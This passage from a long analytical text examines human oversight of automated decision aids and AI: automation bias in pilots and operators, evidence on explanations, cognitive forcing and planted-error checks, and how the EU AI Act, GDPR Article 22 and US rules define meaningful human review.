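Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, and cause either to stall. Pilots need to know which has stalled, because the recovery from a tailplane stall is roughly the opposite of the recovery from a wing stall, but they often can't see the tail from the cockpit.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond. The displays were right 70% of the time.

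Accurate information from either display helped. When the information was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid at all, and the loss was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. The stall rate was 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. If $r$ is the share of the time that the aid is right, it breaks even when

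$$18r + 89(1 - r) = 30, \qquad r \approx 0.83$$

On these figures, an aid that is right only 70% of the time would raise the stall rate from 30% to about 39%. (With nine pilots in a group, the rates are rough.)

The status display did harm even though it left the choice of response to the pilot, because a pilot who believes that the ice is on the tail already knows from training what to do. A description leaves room for judgement only if somebody who believes it could still reasonably choose between several actions. The 40–45% chance of flooding in Waterproef left plenty of room for judgement, while a message that the dike will break at six o'clock would leave almost none, even though it recommends no action.

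In Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system classified approaching aircraft as threats. That classification is formally analysis, but in an air defence unit it comes close to an order to fire. The operators went along with it even though they had noticed that some of the displays were wrong. As Jovchevski and colleagues recount, the missiles hit a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 and killed three aircrew.

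Sarter and Schroeder recommend status displays over commands in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Commands have an advantage when there are only seconds to act. A pilot who is about to stall may not have time to work out a response from a diagnosis, but most evacuations allow more time.

### Crossing from analysis to selection

A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and others pooled 18 experiments to see what happens as automation takes over more of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished, which range from acquiring information to carrying out a decision. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later described the result, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, as a trade-off in which more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. (DOA stands for degree of automation, and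 the lumberjack effect is the idea that taller trees fall harder.)

The meta-analysis measured this with a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls. Six of the experiments compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also helped select the action.

| Performance | All experiments | Experiments that crossed from analysis to selection |
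| --- | --- | --- |
| While the automation worked | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| After it broke down | −0.34 | −0.90 |

People seem to become most vulnerable when automation moves from analyzing information to selecting an action. One explanation is that choosing an action themselves keeps the situation fresh in their minds, which makes it easier to take over when the automation stops.

The correlation of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Judging by the results for each experiment, it appears to be based on only two of the six experiments, since few of them tested what happened after a complete breakdown. A rank correlation also measures only how consistently performance fell, not how far. In most of the 18 experiments, the participants were students.

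In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the trade-off predicted by the lumberjack model. They studied expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator who used software that helped them run test procedures. They found no support for the trade-off and concluded that the model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

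Wickens and colleagues object that the experiment was not a proper test of the trade-off. A valve in the plant failed, but the software that helped the operators kept working, and more help from working software could easily make a faulty valve easier to deal with. The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance, and the operators' own ratings showed that they felt more out of touch as the automation increased. These are good objections, but they only remove evidence against the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues accept that whether it holds in real workplaces "remains an open issue".

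Making automation more transparent is a possible remedy, but it has also had mixed results. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that transparency helped operators when the automation controlled individual plant components, but found no such benefit when it carried out whole procedures.

### From cockpits to policy

These results apply only partly to policy. Most of the failures in the meta-analysis were breakdowns that left someone to do the job by hand. When a scenario model fails, it usually keeps producing plausible numbers from a wrong assumption, which is closer to the inaccurate display that Sarter and Schroeder's pilots faced.

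Even those pilots had an advantage over ministers, because an aircraft shakes when it is about to stall, and a good simulator does the same. Ministers considering an untried policy get no such warning. If the foot-and-mouth models had shown only the expected epidemic under each policy, without recommending one, ministers would still have had no way to notice that the models might overstate infection between neighbouring farms.

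In policy, differences in values are a better reason to withhold a recommendation than the risk of error. All pilots want to avoid a stall, but officials who agree on every forecast can still weigh deaths against money differently, as in Kolen and van Gelder's flood calculation. A system that recommends an action has to use a particular set of weights, which the official may never see.

But describing consequences does not protect judgement well if the description leaves out one of the main ones. In Waterproef, decision-makers saw death estimates but not what an evacuation would cost.

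### Evidence for and against a hypothesis

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which falls between a bare description and a recommendation. The person starts with a hypothesis, such as "this mole is a melanoma", and the system supplies evidence for and against it. The person can then ask for evidence for and against a different diagnosis. The rationale is that people tend to fix on a recommendation when they see one, but stay in control and consider more hypotheses when they test their own. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working version for images of skin cancer.

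Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turn the proposal into a calculation. Each piece of evidence $x$ gets a weight for or against the hypothesis $h$:

$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

The weight is positive if the evidence is more common when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and negative if it is less common. If the pieces of evidence are independent, their weights can be added together.

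Suppose an engineer suspects that a dike is about to fail. Muddy water is seeping out behind it, which happens at 60% of dikes that fail and 10% of dikes that hold (all figures here are invented). That gives a weight of log 6, or +1.8. The river is still below the level the dike was built for, which is true of 20% of dikes that fail and 50% of dikes that hold. That gives a weight of log 0.4, or −0.9. The weights add up to +0.9, so on balance the evidence points to failure.

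If one dike in ten fails in such a storm, the odds of failure start at 1 to 9. The two weights multiply those odds by 6 × 0.4 = 2.4, which brings the probability of failure to only 21%, so the dike will still probably hold. An engineer who sees the weights but not the starting odds could easily be too alarmed.

Le and colleagues tested the approach on house prices. Participants saw six facts about a house, such as its age and location, and judged whether its price was low, medium or high. They spread 100 points across the three answers to show how confident they were. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence behind it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw the evidence for and against all three answers, also without a prediction.

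People who saw the evidence on all three answers made more accurate decisions than either other group and followed the model less often when it was wrong. They were also slightly more likely than those who saw the prediction to reject the model when it was right.

This is encouraging, but the task favoured the approach. Le and colleagues had balanced the data, with a third of the houses in each price range, so ignoring the starting odds could do no harm. The balance also meant that the answer with the highest total weight was always the model's own prediction, so a participant who added up the evidence could work out the hidden recommendation.

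The participants' written reasons also fit the theory poorly. Miller wants evidence to support people's own thinking, but participants who saw the evidence on every answer relied on it more, and on their own background knowledge less, than the other groups did. That may have been wise for house prices. It would be worrying if the dike engineer did the same, because she is there in case she knows something that isn't in the model.

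*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports another experiment, which didn't reproduce the gain. Participants' decisions did not improve significantly. They made little use of the evidence, and their thinking looked much like that of people using ordinary AI advice. Two experiments with different materials don't settle whether the approach works, but they suggest that it depends heavily on people making an effort.

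Miller accepts that recommendations may still be the best way to improve large numbers of decisions. Nobody at Zalando, for example, could weigh the evidence for and against every price in 12 countries.

### Many futures and no single forecast

Robust decision-making starts from plans instead of evidence. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American policy research institute, set it out in 2003 for problems where experts can't agree on the probabilities.

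Analysts take a few plans and simulate each one in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, each with a different combination of assumptions. They mark the runs in which a plan misses its goals, then look for the conditions those runs share. Officials can change the plan to deal with those conditions, and the analysts test it again. People then choose among the remaining plans, knowing roughly what protection against each kind of failure would cost.

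A small example shows why this can lead to a different choice. Suppose a city is choosing among three plans for its dike. The sea may rise slowly or fast, and developers may build few or many new homes behind the dike. The table gives the combined cost of construction and flood damage in millions of euros, along with one expert's probabilities. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Slow rise, few homes (40%) | Slow rise, many homes (30%) | Fast rise, few homes (20%) | Fast rise, many homes (10%) | Expected cost | Largest regret |
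| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the present dike | 100 | 200 | 600 | 1,500 | 370 | 900 |
| Raise it in stages | 250 | 300 | 650 | 900 | 410 | 300 |
| Raise it now | 500 | 500 | 550 | 600 | 520 | 400 |

A plan's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best plan for that future. In the last future, raising the dike now would cost 600 and keeping the present one would cost 1,500, so keeping it has a regret of 900.

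Keeping the present dike has the lowest expected cost, but raising it in stages has the smallest maximum regret. The expected costs depend partly on the chance of a fast rise with many homes, which nobody knows well. If that chance is above about 15%, and the mildest future is less likely by the same amount, raising the dike in stages also has the lowest expected cost. Above 30%, raising it now does. Three experts who put the chance at 10%, 20% and 35% would recommend three different plans, and a council that heard only one of them wouldn't know how easily a different estimate could change the advice.

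More usefully, the search for failures shows that the present dike does very badly only if the sea rises fast and developers build many homes. The council controls building permits, and if it refuses them, keeping the present dike is never more than €50 million worse than the best alternative. The table leaves out the cost of having fewer homes, which could be large. RAND researchers did a real analysis of this sort for a water agency in southern California and found that the agency's plan became expensive mainly when a sharp fall in rainfall coincided with smaller imports of water and less rain soaking into the ground.

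Choosing the smallest maximum regret is still a rule that names a plan, so software that applies it automatically is making a recommendation. The rule is also slightly strange, because adding a plan it rejects can change which plan it chooses. Suppose someone adds a storm barrier that costs 600 if the sea rises slowly and 450 if it rises fast, because the national government would then pay a share. The barrier's maximum regret is 500, so the rule doesn't choose it. But the barrier lowers the best achievable cost in the fast-rise futures, which increases the maximum regret of raising the dike in stages from 300 to 450. The maximum regret of raising the dike now stays at 400, so the rule chooses that plan instead. Whoever draws up the list of plans therefore still has some influence over the result.

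Simulating thousands of futures won't reveal a mistake they all share, either. In 2001, analysts would have done well to test the contiguous cull in futures where neighbouring farms rarely infected each other, but someone would first have had to doubt the assumption that infection often spread between neighbours.

Showing many futures also changes what people choose. In a 2017 experiment by Min Gong, Lempert and colleagues, participants used either scenarios or forecasts to pick a strategy for managing a fishery. Neither group received a recommendation, and both explored the options in much the same way. The scenario group more often chose a strategy that did well across the range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst ones. A planner may want this effect, but it came from the display and not from preferences the participants already had.

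### Deciding before seeing the advice

An organisation that wants to keep recommendations can change when people see them. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways to do this in 2021 with 199 participants. Some saw the AI's recommendation only if they asked for it, some had to make their own decision first, and some had to wait 30 seconds to see it. These designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing, reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation straight away.

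But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to prevent over-reliance, and the benefits went mainly to those who enjoy thinking hard. Le and colleagues add that such designs take more time and lower trust in the AI.

Experts who commit to an answer first may hold on to it too firmly. In studies that Le and colleagues cite, radiologists who had already formed a view were less likely to use an AI's advice, even when it was more accurate than they were. Another study found no significant difference in accuracy between deciding first and seeing the advice first.

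These results fit together if the remedy mostly makes people more sceptical. The condition for a useful review then applies to the extra overrides. If a reviewer reverses a further share $\Delta h$ of the system's errors and $\Delta f$ of its correct outputs, and $e$ is again the system's error rate, total errors fall only if

$$e\,\Delta h > (1 - e)\,\Delta f$$

Suppose that when a person decides first, she catches 60% of the system's errors instead of 50%, but wrongly overrides 8% of its correct outputs instead of 5%. Deciding first then improves her results only if the system is wrong more than 23% of the time. If the system is wrong less often than that, deciding first makes her results worse, unless the errors she catches are much more harmful than the ones she makes.

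Writing down an answer first also gives an organisation a record of how often its staff would have disagreed with the software, which was the figure missing for the Spanish police.

Jovchevski and colleagues suggest two ways to slow users down after they receive a recommendation. A "reflection machine" would prompt them to think again about the reasons for a decision, and "defeaters" would point to information that undercuts the system's output. Their case for both is philosophical. Okumura's experiment gives some reason to expect that prompts of this kind can work on the software itself, but a tired official who has seen the same question many times may click past it.

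### Explanations that people can check

When an AI explains its recommendation, the explanation often works as an extra argument for accepting it instead of helping the person judge it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and others in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations didn't help people and the AI do better together than either could alone.

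An explanation needs to give the reader something to check. An official can't tell whether a flood warning is right from a chart showing that rainfall contributed 40% to it. Chen and others found in 2023 that charts like this had the effect Bansal saw, while examples of similar cases improved people's decisions. Kim and others found in 2025 that explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People got better at telling the two apart when they had a source to look up or could spot an inconsistency.

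Checking also has to be easy. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people, most of whom had to find the way out of a maze with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route much quicker to verify. They didn't help when checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the maze. A photograph of the seepage with its location would probably help the flood official more than a page of reasoning.

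Lumbroso would go further and state, with every important choice, what would have changed it. "Evacuate tonight" would become "evacuate tonight, unless the warden finds the north gate dry". An official can then send someone to check the gate. She can also test the system by changing that input and seeing whether the recommendation changes as stated. Lumbroso illustrates the idea with examples from his own software projects, so nobody yet knows whether such conditions improve decisions in a control room.

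Stating uncertainty helps in a similar way, by showing people which answers to check. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that showing an AI's confidence helped people rely on it in the right cases but didn't make their decisions more accurate. One likely reason is that people tended to be unsure about the same cases as the AI, so they had no better answer to give. In a 2024 experiment with 404 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had an AI search engine answer medical questions with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". People agreed with it less and got more answers right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers.

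### Planted errors and doubtful cases

Reviewers who rarely see errors become worse at finding them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured this effect in 2005 by asking people to look for tools in cluttered images like those from an airport scanner. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports address this problem by adding fake images of weapons to the screens of real scanners and telling the screener afterwards. An agency could do the same by planting errors in an AI system's output, and it would learn how many its staff catch.

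Wolfe's later experiments suggest that more frequent targets mainly make people more willing to answer "yes", so false alarms rise along with detections. The inequality for cognitive forcing therefore applies here too. Planted errors might be worth having in a flood warning centre, where missing a flood is much worse than a false alarm, but might do harm in an office that processes routine claims with very accurate software. They would also have to be removed reliably before anybody acted on them.

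Reviewers can also check fewer cases. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or making sure borderline answers got a fair mark. The researchers ran workshops with four small groups and measured people's experience, not how many errors they caught.

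Breast cancer screening provides much stronger evidence. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to this procedure or to one in which an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. The radiologists also saw the score and, on high-risk scans, marks on suspicious areas.

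| | With AI | Standard reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Veronica Hernström and colleagues published the first two rows in 2025, and the last row comes from the trial's final results, published in 2026. With the AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers, with hardly any more false alarms. Some cancers would never have caused illness, so finding more isn't automatically good. That is why the last row matters. It counts cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the radiologists missed. There were fewer of these with the AI, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

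The trial both sorted the scans and showed radiologists scores and marks, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each. One radiologist still read every low-risk scan. A hospital that dropped that reading would save far more work, but no person would look at a scan with a tumour if the AI gave it a low score.

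## What does the law require of the person who decides?

Lawmakers have required a person to take part in some decisions so that software doesn't make them alone, as it would if no radiologist read the low-risk mammograms. They have been much less clear about what that person must do. Most of the duties fall on the companies and agencies that build or use the software, and several rules require fewer safeguards when a person makes the decision.

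### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseers to:

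- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias)
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely

Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

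None of these duties applies yet. The rules were due to apply to high-risk systems of the first kind from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products.

Nothing in the list requires the overseer to examine a particular case. An official could fully understand the software, know about automation bias, have a stop button, and still approve every case without reading it.

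The duty concerning automation bias is especially weak. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but note that it requires providers only to make awareness of the bias possible. Awareness may not help much, since the pilots who obeyed a false fire message already knew the right rule. Green also cites evidence that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

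The duty also falls only on the vendor, although the deployer matters too. A vendor can put a warning about over-reliance on the first screen, but the city deploying the system decides whether one official handles ten districts. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty wherever they control the causes of the bias. That is a sensible reading of the Act, but the text doesn't say it explicitly.

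Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. A deployer can't act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because pairs who shared the job in Skitka's flying experiment did no better than people working alone. Even then, two people who start from the same wrong match may make the same mistake. The requirement doesn't apply to police, border and asylum work if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in police work can get someone arrested.

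### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or made with the person's consent.

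European and British data protection authorities say an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign each decision. Green quotes their guidance, which rules out a "token gesture" and a decision that someone has merely "rubber-stamped".

The Court of Justice of the EU went further in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, and banks use its scores when they decide on loans. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it, although the bank appears to be the one deciding. Laux and Ruschemeier stress that this can be true even if the bank's employee has both the formal and the substantive power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could comply fully with Article 14 of the AI Act and still be making automated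 decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The judgment's test is what actually determined the outcome rather than who had formal authority, which is better than checking for a signature. But the test is hard to apply, because bank staff who agree with a score might have refused the same people without it, much as the Dane County judge usually matched recommendations without seeing them. A court would need more than the rate of agreement to show that a bank draws strongly on a score, such as an internal rule against lending below a certain score or a sample of decisions made without the score.

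These laws mainly protect individuals from decisions about them, so decisions that affect a whole city or country can fall outside both. A flood model that works from river gauges processes no personal data, so Article 22 doesn't apply to an evacuation order based on it. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses probably doesn't include an epidemic model that ministers consult about a lockdown.

### "Meaningful", "independent" and "appropriate"

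The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act allows most solely automated decisions but sets tighter limits on those that involve sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes solely automated decisions must inform the people affected, let them contest the decision and give them access to human intervention. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

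A lender therefore doesn't owe its customers these safeguards if its staff are meaningfully involved in the decision, and the lender is the first to judge whether their involvement is meaningful.

Arizona's HB 2175, passed in 2025 to take effect in July 2026, requires a health insurer's medical director to review a case individually before the insurer denies the claim on medical grounds. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, though the word "solely" still allows the director to rely on them heavily.

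A clear strength of the Arizona rule is that it applies only to denials. Software can approve a claim by itself, and a doctor who reviews a proposed denial can only uphold it or change it to an approval. Her review can therefore prevent wrongful denials but can't cause any. The drawback is that the insurer will sometimes pay for treatment the patient didn't need.

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the circumstances. It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the directive covers weapon systems, so it offers little guidance on software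 that suggests a target to a commander who then orders an ordinary strike.

### Human review as a way out of the rules

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. According to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), agencies using "high-impact" AI must assess its effects on privacy and civil rights, train staff, let affected people appeal and invite public feedback, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements.

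Under the memo, a system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The Department of Homeland Security has used this wording to exclude several tools that the memo presumes to be high-impact, arguing that the department doesn't fully rely on their output.

Froude, who works for the advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls it a myth that people can review an AI output without being influenced by it. Her case is strong if she means any influence at all, since judges in Dane County and Utah moved towards the recommendations they saw. But the Utah judges still disagreed with about half of the recommendations, so the output didn't determine their decisions, and DHS may be right about some of its tools. DHS would need to show this for each tool, and having a human reviewer isn't enough to show it.

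One disputed tool is a surveillance tower that scans the border, works out whether a moving object is likely to be a person, and alerts agents. DHS argues that the AI "merely alerts" them. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

Both descriptions are accurate. The agents decide whether to arrest the person they find, but the tower's alerts have already determined whom they meet, and they never learn whom the tower failed to detect. The dispute is over whether sending agents to confront someone is itself an action with a significant effect. If it is, the alert is clearly a principal basis for that action.

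The AI Act contains a similar exemption. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system on the high-risk list can be exempt from that classification if, for example, it only performs a preparatory task or improves work that a person has already completed. A system that looks for patterns in past decisions can also qualify if it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Systems that profile people can't use the exemption.

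The provider makes and documents this assessment itself. Laux and Ruschemeier object that no authority checks the assessment before the system goes on sale, and that software meant only to support a decision can still sway it. They would let a provider claim the exemption only after checking its safeguards against automation bias. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat human involvement as a separate issue in classification.

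### Who takes the blame?

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for meaningful human input. None of those seven defined "meaningful" precisely. His main objection, however, is that a promise of human review makes people willing to accept software they would otherwise reject.

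Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case about a risk score called COMPAS. The court was worried about errors and bias in such scores, but allowed judges to use them in sentencing as long as the judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them. If it is acceptable only when it doesn't change the sentence, there is no reason to use it.

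He also argues that oversight rules move blame from the people who choose a system to those who operate it. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, which would mean that investigators had to reject 24 of every 25 matches to avoid pursuing the wrong person.

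Green draws on Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator takes the blame for a failure, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and its makers much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish adds that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency, which is the job these operators are given. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) quotes Elish on this point and describes the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. Investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time, but also that Uber hadn't done enough to make sure drivers were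 watching the road.

Both the driver and Uber were at fault. Elish's idea is a useful reminder to investigate beyond the operator, but not a reason to excuse an operator who had the time and means to prevent the harm. As Green accepts, the officers in Detroit could also have investigated properly.

### Proof before adoption

Green would instead require proof before adoption. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. He argues that the algorithm's role should be smaller the more the decision calls for individual discretion and the less trustworthy the algorithm is. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, because better review can't fix a system whose purpose is unjust.

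The agency would then test the review itself, first in quick experiments with members of the public and then with the officials who would do the job. If the results were good, it would publish them and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is a Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordinance that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. Monitoring would continue after adoption, which matters because the effects of Kentucky's bail reform faded over several years.

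Green's rule is much better than requiring a signature, but it favors decisions made without an algorithm. They are the default whenever evidence is missing, and nobody has to prove that they are any good. Meehl's comparisons of clinicians and formulas suggest that they often aren't. If a score would have prevented injuries to children, delaying it for two years while the agency gathers evidence also does harm.

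Early experiments could also lead an agency to reject a useful system. In the child protection trial that reduced injuries, the benefit may have come from the team's discussion, and an online test with members of the public would probably not have detected it. A short randomised trial with real cases, like the one in Dane County, would be more informative, but an agency can justify one only if the system already looks reasonably safe.

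### Can oversight rules be made to work?

Laux and Ruschemeier are more hopeful about Article 14, provided that courts take seriously its requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system. On their reading, a provider that merely warns users about automation bias hasn't done enough if the warning makes no difference. They propose that the technical standards now being drafted for the Act should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. The legal duty would then become more demanding as the research improves, without a new law.

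They also want those standards to cover other biases, including algorithm aversion. The Act mentions only over-reliance, so a cautious provider might design its system to make reviewers doubt correct outputs. Lawmakers may have left out the other biases deliberately, accepting some extra errors to protect human autonomy, but there is no explanation in the legislative history.

Enforcement would still be difficult. One bad decision can't prove automation bias, because careful people also make mistakes. Sometimes people can't agree on which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest. If the software picks four out of ten men and three out of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. That breaks the provider's rule, but only by a margin of one candidate, and EU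 discrimination law doesn't use a fixed percentage. A recruiter who accepts the list may have been careless or may have reasonably judged it fair.

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The person must have a means of intervening, the information needed to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions describe what the person needs more closely than the legal texts do, though the EDPS doesn't present them as an interpretation of the law.

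The EDPS attributes the last condition largely to employers. Between 2016 and 2019, for example, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices where they differed. Staff were supposed to review the notices and had the power to stop wrong ones, but many processed them without a proper check because their managers set targets for the number issued.

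An experiment by the European Commission's research centre, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, had a similar result. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A person in the process won't protect applicants from discrimination if that person shares the employer's reasons for it.

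### Telling review from a signature

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle a requirement such as effective oversight. A regulator can check that a stop button exists, but finding out whether anyone would press it at the right moment requires studying how people behave.

The easiest evidence to collect is how long each decision took, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts look at the timestamps on decisions. An official who signs 240 files in an eight-hour day has an average of two minutes for each. If a file takes six minutes to read, she can't have read more than a third of them. But timestamps can't prove that a review was real, because a file can be open when nobody is reading it.

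Override rates are a poor substitute. Green notes that some guidance treats a decision as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often, which in effect requires reviewers to disagree regularly. The table uses three invented reviewers to show what this requirement could do when a system is wrong in 300 of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions.

| Reviewer | Errors reversed | Correct outputs reversed | Override rate | Errors left |
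| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signs everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 300 |
| Overrides every tenth case at random | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1,240 |
| Reads the files | 60% | 1% | 2.8% | 217 |

A regulator who looked only at override rates would be most impressed by the second reviewer, who does by far the most harm. The third reviewer, unlike the second, reverses a larger share of errors than of correct outputs. Real review requires this, or $h > f$ in the earlier notation. Someone who signs everything or overrides at random has $h = f$, whatever her override rate.

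This test shows only that the reviewer can tell good outputs from bad ones. Her review might still do more harm than good if the system is accurate enough, which is why the earlier condition also included the system's error rate. The EDPS's definition of meaningful oversight requires improvement, so a judge who independently makes worse decisions than the software wouldn't meet it. She would presumably still count as meaningfully involved under the UK Act. Regulators should probably report the two results separately, because a person's right to a human decision can conflict with their interest in a correct one.

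A regulator could measure $h$ by planting errors among the files, as airports do with fake weapons. If a reviewer catches none of 30, the regulator can be 95% confident that she catches fewer than about 10% of errors like those. The planted errors need to resemble the system's real ones, because the workers who checked greenhouse gas figures caught most misspelled numbers but missed most errors that took accounting knowledge to spot. Measuring $f$ takes more files, because a good reviewer seldom reverses a correct output. The agency could have a separate panel review a few hundred ordinary cases and compare its conclusions with the reviewer's.

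Regulators could also compare how much work it takes to agree with the system and to override it. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, while agreement takes one click. This may stop some bad overrides, but it also gives a tired official a reason to let an error through. Regulators could then check what happened to the staff who overrode the system most often, since the EDPS warns that people won't use a power if they fear the consequences.

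Poor results on planted-error tests should count against the organisation before they count against the reviewer. Otherwise, managers would have another way to blame reviewers for a job nobody could do well. If staff at one agency catch 60% of the planted errors and staff at another catch 10% with the same software, the regulator should look first at how many files each person has to sign.

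## Does the arrangement last as systems improve?

An agency whose staff catch 60% of planted errors this year could get a worse result next year, because daily work with the software may change how carefully they check it. The software will probably have improved by then, which makes useful review harder. The reviewer in the earlier example caught half of a system's errors and wrongly reversed one correct output in twenty, so she reduced errors only if the system was wrong more than 9.1% of the time. If she comes to catch only a quarter of its errors, that threshold rises to 16.7%. With a system that is wrong 12% of the time, her review would reduce errors at first and add to them later, even though she wrongly reverses correct outputs no more often than before.

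The person making the final decision could lose the skill to spot errors, start approving the system's recommendations out of habit, or be swayed by its persuasive output. Their employer could also stop requiring human review because competitors have stopped.

### Losing the skill to check

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres then used it on some dates and not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies they did in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without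 it in the three months after.

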